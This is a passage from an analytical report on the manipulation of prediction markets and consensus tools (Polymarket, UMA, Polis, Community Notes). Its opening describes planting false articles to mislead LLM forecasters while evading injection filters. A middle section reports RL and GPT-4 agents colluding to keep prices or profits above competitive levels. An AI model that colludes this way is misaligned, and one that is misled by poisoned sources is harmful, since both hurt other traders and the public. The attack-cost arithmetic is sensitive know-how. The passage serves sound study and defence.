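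Larger models are vulnerable too. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested recent models from five providers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.20. Placing one false article among the passages a model read reversed 74% of the forecasts that had opposed it on prediction-market questions, and about 82% on stock questions. The articles contained no instructions to the model, so a filter for prompt injection would have found nothing.

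The models could not reliably tell false articles from genuine ones. When four of them judged passages one at a time, they called 98% of the false ones fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones. When told that exactly one of five passages was false, which a real forecaster would not know, they picked the right one 94% of the time.

Systems that searched more were more likely to be misled by a false article. Zhang and Stadie rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from their published descriptions. Both combine the forecasts of several agents or runs that each search for news. The rebuilt systems found the false article in about 90% of runs, far more often than a system that searched once. On political questions, the article reversed 63% of the AIA system's opposing forecasts and 74% of the Grok system's, compared with 31% for the system that searched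 once. The rebuilt systems searched archives of fewer than 5,000 passages, where a false article competes with fewer others than it would on the web. But Lu and Zhang's forecasters still found 84% of the planted articles in a much larger archive.

Neither study included trading, but misled traders could make manipulation profitable. Suppose an LMSR market with b set to 100 is correctly priced at 20%. An attacker spends $13 on Yes contracts, which raises the price to 30%, and publishes a false article. AI traders who believe it push the price to 70%. The attacker then sells its contracts for $34, making a $21 profit at the expense of the traders who should have corrected the distortion. After the sale, the price is still 58%.

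The available defences help only against small attacks or have serious drawbacks. Lu and Zhang's forecasters were safe from unknown publishers when they read only from an approved list, but an attacker could get round this by faking the name of an approved publisher. Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median worked against one false article but failed when the false ones outnumbered the rest. Zhang and Stadie combined a similar method with a filter for suspicious passages. The combination withstood four false articles but not sixteen. Even without an attack, it changed 29% of the system's decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine news.

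### Collusion without an agreement

AI traders might also leave a price uncorrected because correcting it would reduce their profits. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated informed traders that used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the rewards of its past actions. According to the summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the programs learned to react too weakly to their information, which kept their profits above the competitive level and made prices less informative. The programs did not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

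The earlier example based on Kyle's model shows why this pays. Without a manipulator, four competing traders who know the contract's value earn an average of $20 each before research costs, and the price removes four-fifths of the uncertainty about that value. If they traded less, acting together as a single trader, they would earn $25 each, and the price would remove only half of the uncertainty.

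Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that programs can come to hold back from aggressive trading. When prices are not too efficient and the traders' information advantage is not too large, programs can learn to punish a rival that trades too aggressively. They can also hold back because they share a learning bias. For example, a program that loses money by chance on a large trade may avoid large trades from then on. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade too little, even in an efficient market and without any threat of punishment.

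The evidence on language models comes mostly from simulated pricing and auctions. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 agents setting prices for competing firms quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in their instructions moved the prices up or down. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied sellers in a market where buyers and sellers post offers continuously. The survey also reports that these sellers colluded much more when they could message one another and less under regulatory oversight.

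The seller experiments show that language models can coordinate when they gain from high prices. Traders in a prediction market gain from exploiting wrong prices instead, so the experiments don't show that language models would leave a wrong forecast uncorrected. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulation is closer to a prediction market, but its traders were much simpler programs than language models.

### Mixed models, disclosure and monitoring

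Using different models reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from four families, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten traders with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and adding more traders cannot raise that number above 2.5. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation almost as much, to 0.44, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

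Mixing models would give less protection against false news. On prediction-market questions, Zhang and Stadie's false articles reversed 73% to 77% of opposing forecasts for each of the four models they compared. Traders relying on different news sources might be better protected than traders using different models to read the same article.

Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider requiring operators to disclose which model each account uses, but they didn't test this. Disclosure would let a forecasting site give less weight to a group of copies, as in the example with 20 people and 80 copies. It would work best with honest operators whose agents happen to share errors, because a dishonest operator could name a different model or claim to be human. Publishing the information would show attackers which model to target, so keeping it private would be safer.

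Begin and colleagues also recommend monitoring the effective number of forecasters, which doesn't depend on operators' honesty. But a platform needs a long record to estimate it. If the correlation between two accounts' errors over 50 questions is 0.40, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.61. An operator could also add random noise to each account's forecasts, which would make the crowd look more diverse but make its forecasts less accurate. And a high correlation doesn't prove that accounts are copies, since well-informed people also tend to agree.

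Collusion and manipulation are harder to detect from forecasts or prices alone. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), a study of simulated market manipulation, argues that monitors need to connect agents' messages, requests and market conditions over time, because a single request may reveal little. Different companies hold different parts of these records. An exchange can see the trades on its own market but usually not the agents' instructions, while an AI company can see what its own models receive and write but not what a rival's models do.

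## Attacks on how bets are settled

A trader can also cheat a prediction market without distorting its forecast by interfering with whatever decides the payout. The trader might change the event itself, influence the people who rule on the outcome, or cancel a bet that is about to lose. Monitoring prices would miss much of this, because the price may be undistorted until the last few seconds.

### Betting on something you can change

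Markets on a company's own projects attract people who know how the work is going and can often speed it up or slow it down. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market on whether a project will finish on time. Traders disagree about its chances, and each can pay to raise or lower the log-odds of success. Everyone who has bet then helps or harms the project, depending on which outcome they bet on.

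Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted. With two equally cautious traders, it cancels completely only if the market price is 50%. A given change in log-odds moves probabilities near 50% the most. For example, an increase of 0.2 raises 50% to 55% but 10% only to 12%. When the price is below 50%, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so the optimist gains more from each bit of effort and pushes harder. The pessimist pushes harder when the price is above 50%, for the same reason. Opening the market therefore moves the project's chances towards 50%, but not past it.

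Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, studied traders who decide the outcome by voting. Suppose Alex and Bailey each vote 0 or 1, and a contract pays the average vote in dollars. Before the vote, Alex trades in an LMSR market with b = 100 and a starting price of 50%, and Bailey may trade afterwards. If Bailey is likely to trade, Alex can raise the price to 80% and vote 1. Bailey then does best by raising it to 100% and also voting 1, whatever Bailey knows about the question. Alex earns $47, Bailey earns $22, and the sponsor loses $69, the most it can lose.

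Alex and Bailey don't need to agree on this beforehand. Alex stops at 80% because, at any higher price, Bailey would earn more by lowering the price to 50% and voting 0.

Chakraborty and Das model a market settled by the average vote of two people: Alex, who trades in it, and Bailey, who may trade. They assume that Bailey votes honestly if Bailey doesn't trade. When Bailey is unlikely to trade, Alex's price is an honest estimate of the average vote. But if Alex has no idea what Bailey knows, the two collude once Bailey's chance of trading exceeds 20%. A market is therefore safer if most of the people who decide the outcome have no bets on it.

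### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Traders can change the price of Bitcoin more easily than the result of an election. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin was worth at least as much at the end of a five-minute period as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new period began every five minutes, day and night. Chainlink, a data service that combines prices from many exchanges, supplied the Bitcoin price, but the contract used only one reading at the start and one at the end.

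*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence that some traders bought contracts on whether Bitcoin would rise over five minutes, then traded Bitcoin just before the final price was recorded. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 contracts that each pay $1 if Bitcoin rises, which has a 50% chance of happening. The trader buys $2 million of Bitcoin in the last ten seconds, which raises the chance to 75% and adds $5,000 to the contracts' expected payout. The price then falls back, and the trader resells the Bitcoin at a loss of 0.05%, or $1,000. The trader gains $4,000 on average, before fees. A small price change can be enough to alter the outcome because half of all five-minute price changes were below 0.07%.

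Dai and colleagues looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. This increase was about 3.9 times as large in the 6% of periods when the contract was still close to even odds as in the others. Genuine news would have had a more lasting effect on prices, but about a quarter of the price movement in those close periods reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the rest.

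Dealers could have made some of these trades to hedge contracts they had sold. Dai and colleagues think hedging is unlikely to explain the pattern, because dealers' exposure built up throughout each period, while the Bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end.

The amount that manipulators earned is less certain. Dai and colleagues labelled the 10% of periods with the most unusual final ten seconds as manipulated. They then classed 821 wallets as manipulators because they had traded in at least five of these periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Over eight weeks, these wallets gained $8.2 million in the periods labelled manipulated, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. But because wallets were selected partly for their profits, the group would show a gain in these periods even if its members were just lucky. The wallets roughly broke even in other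 periods, as lucky traders also would.

Even traders who never deal with a manipulator can lose. In a model by Dai and colleagues, Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may be an attempt to push the price and win a bet, so they raise their prices less in response to it. Genuine late buying then has less chance of lifting the price above its starting level. In their numerical example, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out only 47% of the time. Manipulation also makes the Bitcoin price less informative in this model. In Hanson and Oprea's model, by contrast, manipulators attract informed traders and improve accuracy.

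### Longer periods and average prices

In August 2026, Polymarket began settling these contracts on average prices instead of single readings. It started with 30-second averages for the five-minute contract and moved to 60 seconds a week later. With a 60-second average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price a sixth as much. If the gain to the trader in the example also fell to a sixth, the extra expected payout would be $833, less than the $1,000 loss on the Bitcoin. The trader could push for the whole minute, but that would cost more and give others time to trade against it.

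| Measure | February–April | May–early August | Mid-August–October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement price | Single reading | Single reading | 60-second average |
| Increase in net Bitcoin trading in the last ten seconds | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Increase in price movement in the last ten seconds | 15% | 7% | None detectable |
| Wins for a side priced at 10% or less, after a large push in its favour | 34% | 27% | 2.5% |
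| Wins for such a side in normal periods | 1.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The increases are relative to the rest of each five-minute period and to trading before Polymarket launched these contracts. The win rates use the contract's price ten seconds before the end for contracts settled by single readings, and 60 seconds before the end for those settled by the average.

The win rates show how easily late trades could decide a contract, but not why people traded, because a large purchase raises the chance that the price ends higher whether or not the buyer holds a contract. The extra late trading in close periods disappeared after the switch, which is better evidence of manipulation. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the full minute instead.

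Longer contracts are also harder to manipulate, because the price has more time to move so far from its starting level that a push can't reverse the result. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract used the same kind of single price reading, but net trading in the last ten seconds rose by only about 7%, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

A person could push the price by hand, but software is much better suited to a ten-second window that recurs 288 times a day. The 921 wallets that met the same definition of a manipulator before the switch traded in an average of about 20 periods a day. Dai and colleagues don't identify which of them used software. A simple program could push the price without a language model.

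### How UMA settles a dispute

Most events can't be settled by reading a price, so somebody has to decide what happened. Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain service whose token holders vote on disputed results. NexusFi, a trading website, describes the process:

1. A proposer submits a result and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can challenge the result within two hours. If nobody does, it becomes final.
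3. A first challenge cancels the proposal and starts a new round, so one frivolous challenge can't force a vote.
4. A second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders, who vote over 48 to 72 hours.
5. UMA counts the votes by the number of tokens behind them, and the contract pays out accordingly.

Because votes depend on tokens, splitting them among many accounts gives an attacker no extra votes. But a wealthy attacker needs only one account.

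Several large disputes have arisen from ambiguous wording. One contract asked whether Strategy, a company that holds Bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* reports that the contract drew more than $60 million in trading. Some traders argued that Strategy had sold Bitcoin before the deadline, although it disclosed the sale later. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power backed "No".

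Two weeks later, traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement with Iran counted as a "permanent" peace deal. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) put the market at $345 million, while ZippFeed reported $120 million for the disputed contract. More than 99% of the voting power had backed "Yes" while voting was still open.

Such lopsided votes don't prove that the result was right or that anyone manipulated it. Voters may have agreed on how to read the rules, or smaller holders may have followed larger ones. Clearer contract wording would leave both honest and dishonest voters less room to choose.

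### Voters with money on the result

Some UMA voters have bets on the questions they decide. Barron's (2026) reviewed a random sample of 50 disputed Polymarket questions from a four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and every such voter chose the side they had bet on. The share of disputes with a voter who had a stake was much lower in a different set, at nearly one in five (Yellow, *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*). *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a similar investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*.

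These counts could miss voters who bet through a separate wallet. But a matching bet and vote don't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is "Yes" has good reason both to buy "Yes" and to vote for it.

A few wallets can often decide the result of a UMA vote on a disputed Polymarket contract. Yellow reports that the ten largest wallets held more than half the votes in most disputes. Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a UMA vote and that the system spreads authority across the market. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the process "messy" and said fixes were coming.

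### When buying votes pays

An attacker can profit by buying tokens, winning the vote and selling the tokens afterwards. Suppose the attacker holds N contracts that each pay $1. They have a chance p₀ of paying out after an honest vote and p₁ after the attacker buys n tokens. The attacker expects to lose d dollars per token between buying and reselling. The attack pays if

N × (p₁ − p₀) > n × d + F

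where F is the expected penalty, such as the chance of a fine multiplied by its size.

Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* shows one voting round in which holders voted with 19.2 million tokens. An attacker would need slightly more than that to outvote them all. If tokens cost $1 each and the attacker could resell them at 70 cents, the loss would be about $5.8 million. If the attacker also held 10 million contracts with a 10% chance of winning an honest vote, guaranteeing a win would add $9 million to the contracts' expected value. The attack would then be profitable if the expected penalty were below $3.2 million.

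The attack could cost more than this, because buying so many tokens would drive up their price. But it could be much cheaper if other voters had bets on the same side. If the holders of 6 million of the 19.2 million tokens already favoured the attacker's answer, another 7.2 million would be enough. An attacker who already owned the tokens would lose only as much as the attack reduced their value.

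An attacker may also be able to use the same tokens to vote in several disputes at once. The round on Betmoar's dashboard covered seven markets, so an attacker with bets on all seven could have paid for the votes once and profited from each market. To deter this, the likely losses from an attack must exceed the combined value of the attacker's bets in a round, but the voting tokens don't automatically become more valuable as betting grows.

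### Changes to the voting system

In August 2025, UMA restricted who could propose results for Polymarket bets. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) reports that UMA approved 37 addresses. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that inexperienced users had often made proposals too early, causing delays of up to four days. Anyone could still challenge a proposal, and token holders still decided disputes, so the change did not stop anyone from buying votes.

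OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* describes further controls, including adjustable bonds and restrictions on who can trigger settlement. A larger bond makes a false proposal or frivolous challenge more expensive, but someone with millions of dollars at stake can easily afford a few thousand more.

Polymarket may eventually replace UMA's token with its own for settling disputes, according to The Paypers' *Polymarket overhauls exchange infrastructure, launches USDC-backed Polymarket USD token*. Holders of the new token would have the same conflict of interest if they could bet. The investor Nic Carter told Yellow that Polymarket should decide disputes itself. One company would then be accountable for the decisions, but traders would have to trust its judgment and its employees. UMA's process remains in use. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final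 Review* (2026) reports that another market entered final review in December after two challenges.

None of these reports says that AI agents influenced a vote, and a person can buy tokens and vote without automation. Software could help an attacker find ambiguous contracts or large token holders who already have a suitable bet, but the main obstacle is the money needed for the votes.

### Cancelling a losing trade

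Polymarket matches buyers and sellers on its own servers, then records the transfer on a blockchain shortly afterwards. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that traders could exploit the delay by making their side of a matched trade invalid. The transfer then failed and no money changed hands, even though the platform had already told both sides that the trade was complete.

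A trader who can cancel a bet after seeing that it has lost keeps the winning bets and escapes the losing ones. If someone buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each just before a five-minute market closes, with an even chance of winning, they would normally gain or lose $500 and break even on average. If the trader can always cancel a losing bet, the average profit is $250. If cancelling works only half the time, it is $125.

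Shen and colleagues examined 2,037,304 failed transfers between August 2025 and August 2026 and attributed 994,196 of them to attacks. If the attacked trades had gone through, the people who cancelled them would have lost $103.7 million, or 73 cents for every dollar they had bet. Accidental failures should affect winning and losing trades more evenly, so the size of these avoided losses is strong evidence that many of the cancellations were deliberate.

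The $103.7 million is the loss the attackers avoided, not their total profit. They also used cancelled trades to mislead arbitrage bots, which trade on price differences, and to collect rewards Polymarket pays for offering to trade. A bot that treated a reported trade as final could end up with an unwanted bet on the other side.

Only about 0.3% of transfers failed over the year, but attacks sometimes disrupted the whole platform. In the worst hour, on May 4, 2026, 24.3% of transfers failed. Polymarket replaced its settlement contracts in April and moved users to a new type of wallet in May. These changes reduced the problem but did not end it, because a matched trade is still provisional until the blockchain records it. Shen and colleagues also found 167 similar contracts outside Polymarket that together held at least $23 million.

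The attacks averaged more than 2,700 a day, and each attacker had only a short time to act, so automation was essential. The attackers also created disposable wallets in bulk, so blocking one account did little to stop them. Ordinary scripts can do all of this, and Shen and colleagues don't attribute the attacks to AI agents.

### The US rule on manipulable contracts

US law allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Dai and colleagues note that staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reaffirmed in a 2026 advisory that this rule applies to event contracts. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has said that the agency has authority over these contracts, according to Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote*.

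The requirement covers registered exchanges such as Kalshi. It is less clear how far it protects traders on Polymarket's international site, even though the company has acquired a US-licensed exchange.

Exchanges sometimes judge for themselves whether their contracts meet the rules. In November 2025, CME Group, a large US derivatives exchange, certified to the CFTC that its hourly event contracts complied. Those contracts settle on an average price over the final 30 seconds or minute, so briefly moving the price has less effect on the settlement. The rules have not kept shorter contracts off regulated exchanges. Kalshi added fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August 2026.

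Polymarket announced its move to average prices on July 30, 2026, a month after Dai and colleagues first published their findings and two weeks after Bloomberg reported them. In describing the change, the researchers do not mention an order from a regulator.

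## Voting systems that reward agreement across groups

UMA weights votes by tokens. Deliberation tools are meant to give everyone an equal say, so they count each account as one vote, which gives an operator with ten accounts ten votes.

Suppose a council asks 100 residents about traffic, 60 of them cyclists and 40 drivers. Closing Main Street to cars has 64 supporters and adding pedestrian crossings has 60. If the council ranks the ideas by votes, five fake accounts can put the crossings first. The totals also don't show that all the cyclists want the closure but only 4 drivers do, while 60% of each group want the crossings.

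A bridging algorithm ranks items by their support among people who usually disagree. This makes most false votes less useful, because extra support from a group that already favors an item does little to raise its rank. An attacker has to win over the group that doesn't favor it, or imitate that group's members.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis stores votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Four of the residents might vote like this:

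| Resident | Close Main Street | Cut parking | Widen the ring road | Add crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| 2 | Agree | Agree | No vote | Disagree |
| 3 | Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| 4 | Disagree | No vote | Agree | Disagree |

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes how Polis turns the matrix into groups:

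1. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It places the participants on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the votes vary most. Votes on the first three statements go together here, so they would mostly determine one direction, and votes on crossings the other.
3. It groups participants who are close together on the map. Residents 1 and 2 would probably form one group, and residents 3 and 4 the other.

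Polis then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the non-profit organisation behind Polis, gives the estimate as

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2)

Because of the added numbers, a group that hasn't voted gets an estimate of one half. When all 100 residents have voted, the closure's estimates are 61/62 for the cyclists and 5/42 for the drivers, which multiply to a score of 0.12. The crossings get about 0.60 from each group, for a score of 0.36.

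### False voters in Polis

If an operator adds 40 accounts that vote like cyclists, the closure's share of the total vote rises from 64% to 74%, but its Polis score stays at 0.12. If the accounts instead support the closure but otherwise vote like drivers, 16 of them are enough to raise its score above that of the crossings. In a conversation with dozens of statements, one unusual vote would hardly change an account's place on the map.

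Blocking a statement can take even fewer accounts. Suppose 12 accounts vote so differently from everyone else that Polis puts them in a third group, and all 12 reject the crossings. Total support for the crossings falls only from 60% to 54%, but their score is multiplied by 1/14 and drops to 0.03. The Computational Democracy Project designed the score so that one small, united group could block a statement. This protects real minorities, but it also lets a fake minority block statements.

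The operator can't be sure that the false accounts will form their own group. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the software reports between two and five groups. It reported only two in about three-quarters of the conversations for which he had the number of groups. The false accounts might therefore join an existing group and pull its centre towards them. A large bloc of false accounts could also create the main division on the map, with cyclists and drivers together in one group and the false accounts in the other. In that case, if 40 false accounts all supported the closure, the closure would score 0.62, although 90% of drivers oppose it.

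These are calculations, not observed attacks. Gelauff did not test manipulation, but he excluded two conversations from his study because of doubts about the integrity of their votes. Polis identifies returning participants by a browser cookie, so it may count someone who clears their cookies as a new person. Participants normally have to cast at least seven votes before Polis includes them in the groups, which is a small obstacle for software.

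False accounts can also influence which statements people see. Small and colleagues (2021), who developed Polis, explain that it more often shows statements that are new, likely to build consensus or useful for placing people on the map. According to the formula Gelauff found in the source code, a statement with five "pass" votes is about 1,300 times less likely to appear next than one with five "agree" votes, if both are equally divisive. A few early accounts could therefore make a rival's statement unlikely to appear by voting "pass" on it. This matters most in conversations with many statements, where the typical participant votes on only 15% of those available. Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made Polis choose statements at random, which would have prevented this attack.

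Outsiders have difficulty checking the groups afterwards. Polis starts each calculation from the previous one and doesn't export the intermediate results, so Gelauff couldn't reproduce the published groups. When he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, he got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations. He recommends that organisers clean the votes and run their own analysis once a conversation closes.

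### Other ways to define the groups

An organiser can define the groups in advance, so that participants' votes can't change them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One of its methods ranked statements by their agreement rate in whichever group liked them least, so the larger side couldn't outvote the smaller one. The final statements had at least 84% support on every side.

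The organisers recruited these participants through a network of peacebuilding groups. On an open website, a false voter could claim to belong to the other side. The method also depends on choosing the right groups. If the council had divided residents by age, it might have missed the disagreement between cyclists and drivers.

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on any single division of participants. They instead split participants by their votes on each statement in turn, measure how well the target statement bridges each split, and average the results. One version gives a statement more credit when the people who approve of it disagree with one another about other statements.

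This method holds up better than Polis's when many votes are missing, but that doesn't protect it against false votes. An operator could have two accounts disagree about everything else and then both approve the target. An operator who can submit statements could also add irrelevant ones to create splits unrelated to the real disagreement.

### The Community Notes model

Community Notes doesn't sort people into groups. Its core algorithm places each rater on a scale, which in practice usually reflects political orientation. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the predicted rating, where 1 means Helpful, 0.5 Somewhat Helpful and 0 Not Helpful:

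predicted rating = global average + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The rater intercept is high for people who rate most notes as Helpful. The two factors represent viewpoints, and their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The note intercept is the support that the other terms don't explain. X usually displays a note only if this intercept is above about 0.40.

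The algorithm fits values that keep its predictions close to the actual ratings, while penalising large values. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, points out that it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. When either a shared viewpoint or general helpfulness could explain support, the algorithm therefore attributes much of it to the viewpoint.

The table shows the effect for raters with factors of +0.5 and −0.5, here called right and left. The calculation uses X's penalties but is simplified by holding the raters' values fixed and setting both the global average and the rater intercepts to 0.17.

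| Ratings | Helpful share | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Helpful from the right, 20 Helpful from the left | 100% | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 20 Helpful from the right, 20 Not Helpful from the left | 50% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 40 Helpful from the right | 100% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 400 Helpful from the right | 100% | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 40 Helpful from the right, 4 Helpful from the left | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

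With 40 Helpful ratings from the right, the model predicts a rating of 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.95. The note's intercept is only 0.27 because the raters' shared viewpoint explains part of the support. Another 360 ratings from the right barely raise the intercept, and no number of them could bring it to 0.40. Four Helpful ratings from the left are enough to bring it to 0.40, because a shared viewpoint can't explain them.

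### Synthetic consensus

The last row of the table also shows where the algorithm is vulnerable. The algorithm infers each rater's factor from their past ratings, so an operator can make its accounts appear to have different viewpoints by having them rate old notes differently. When the accounts later all support the same note, they look like people who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X, call this synthetic consensus.

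They tested the idea on a copy of the system, using X's public data up to January 2025, and did not manipulate any notes on the live site. They simulated 100 accounts, each of which rated 100 existing notes to match an assigned viewpoint. The accounts ended up with factors from about −0.4 to 0.4, which covers most of the viewpoints between the two sides in the table.

The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings it would take to lift recent notes over the threshold. Fewer than 10 ratings were enough for up to 10.7% of the notes with scores below the median. That figure assumes the accounts can have any factor from −1 to 1. Within the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached, the share was 7.0%.

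| Notes with an intercept below | Liftable with factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Liftable with factors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the Not Helpful threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the Helpful threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The attack therefore works best on notes already close to the threshold. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be pushed above it with so little effort. A similar attack can push a displayed note below the threshold.

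Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at $30.50 per note. Ten accounts need ten verified phone numbers at $3 a month each, and ten ratings cost 50 cents if someone on California's minimum wage spends ten seconds on each.

This estimate leaves out some preparation costs. If each account first rated 100 notes by hand, as in the simulation, that would add about $50. Accounts must also be at least six months old before they can rate, and keeping ten phone numbers for that long would cost $180. But an operator could reuse the accounts on many notes, and software would make the ratings almost free, though X doesn't offer a public interface for submitting ratings automatically.

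### When a "Not Helpful" rating helps

Selvam and colleagues also found that a Not Helpful rating can raise a note's score. If the raters' values stay fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a straight line to the ratings, with the raters' factors along the horizontal axis. The slope is the note factor, and the line's height at a rater factor of zero is the note intercept.

Suppose 40 raters with a factor of −0.5 all rate a note as Helpful, giving it an intercept of 0.27 in the simplified calculation. A rater at −1 then rates it Not Helpful. The fitted line now drops sharply towards −1 and rises in the other direction, so its height at a factor of zero, which is the intercept, increases to 0.32. If the same rater had chosen Helpful, the intercept would have risen only to 0.28.

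This happens only when the existing raters have similar views and the new rater is more extreme in the same direction. It is probably a minor route for attackers, since the note in the example is still below 0.40. But an honest rater who tries to stop a bad note could occasionally help it.

### Rechecking scores with invited raters

The study covers only the core algorithm, and X has other safeguards. One requires at least four Helpful ratings from each side, which does little against synthetic consensus because the accounts already appear to come from both sides. Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A third looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in suspicious ways, and it becomes more effective as an operator reuses accounts.

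The calculation also assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack, but a note that becomes visible attracts new raters, who may reject it. On the other hand, the study may underestimate the danger, because its method doesn't always find the smallest number of ratings that would work.

X has since deployed a defence that Selvam and colleagues developed. The attack depends on accounts choosing which notes to rate, so X recalculates each note's score using only ratings from contributors it has asked to rate notes. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X doesn't display the note. Everyone can still rate any note, so the check shouldn't slow down the collection of ratings.

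Inviting only a sample of accounts to rate each note would make a single attack much more expensive, but would do less against an operator with many targets. If X invited 1% of accounts for each note, an operator would need about 1,000 accounts, at about $3,000 a month, to have ten of them invited. The same accounts would also supply about ten invited raters for every other note, so an operator who attacked 100 notes in a month would again pay about $30 per note, unless another safeguard caught the accounts.

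Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company. They had access to the system and could get a defence deployed, but they also had an interest in showing that it works. The researchers don't report how many attacks the defence has stopped.

### Suppressing accurate notes

The check on invited raters stops notes from appearing, so it doesn't help a good note that fake accounts have voted down. Truong, Wu and colleagues studied this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) by running X's published code on simulated ratings. They created 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, and matched the pattern of who rated what to X's data. They set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

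Some of the simulated raters deliberately voted against helpful notes. When they made up about 12% of raters and opposed all helpful notes, the algorithm published none. When they opposed only notes that leaned one way, about 20% were enough to block nearly all of those notes without affecting notes that leaned the other way. In polarised populations where people mainly rated notes from their own side or mainly from the other side, as few as 5% could block 90% of the targeted notes.

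X tries to remove unreliable raters by checking whether at least two-thirds of their ratings match the notes' eventual status. This filter worked in the simulations while bad raters were rare. Once there were too many, they changed the notes' statuses, which made their false ratings appear correct.

The 5–20% figure amounts to a similar number of ratings per note as the ten in Selvam and colleagues' study. The simulated notes had 92 ratings on average, so 5–20% is about 5 to 18 false ratings on each. The main difference is the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to change one note can send a few accounts to it, but blocking every note from one side requires raters across the platform. About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, and 5% of them would be about 58,000 accounts.

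Even when everyone was honest, the simulated algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes under the most favourable realistic conditions, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in how generous they were. A low publication rate is therefore not evidence of an attack. A sudden drop in the rate for notes on one side would be more suspicious, but the algorithm's estimates of which way a note leans can be inaccurate.

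The raters in these simulations follow simple rules, and their views differ along only one dimension. The results show how the algorithm responds to a given share of bad raters, but not what share of X's raters are bad.

There is some evidence that people organise such campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note lost its Helpful status after about 24 hours, though other raters may have caused the change. Researchers found at least 20 other such requests by this channel and another. The campaign didn't need false accounts or AI, and real followers with genuine rating histories would pass any identity check.

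### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule that would make notes harder to suppress. X would publish a note if the evidence from the note's raters were at least as strong as the evidence for notes it had already published. Such a rule can also make it easier to promote bad notes.

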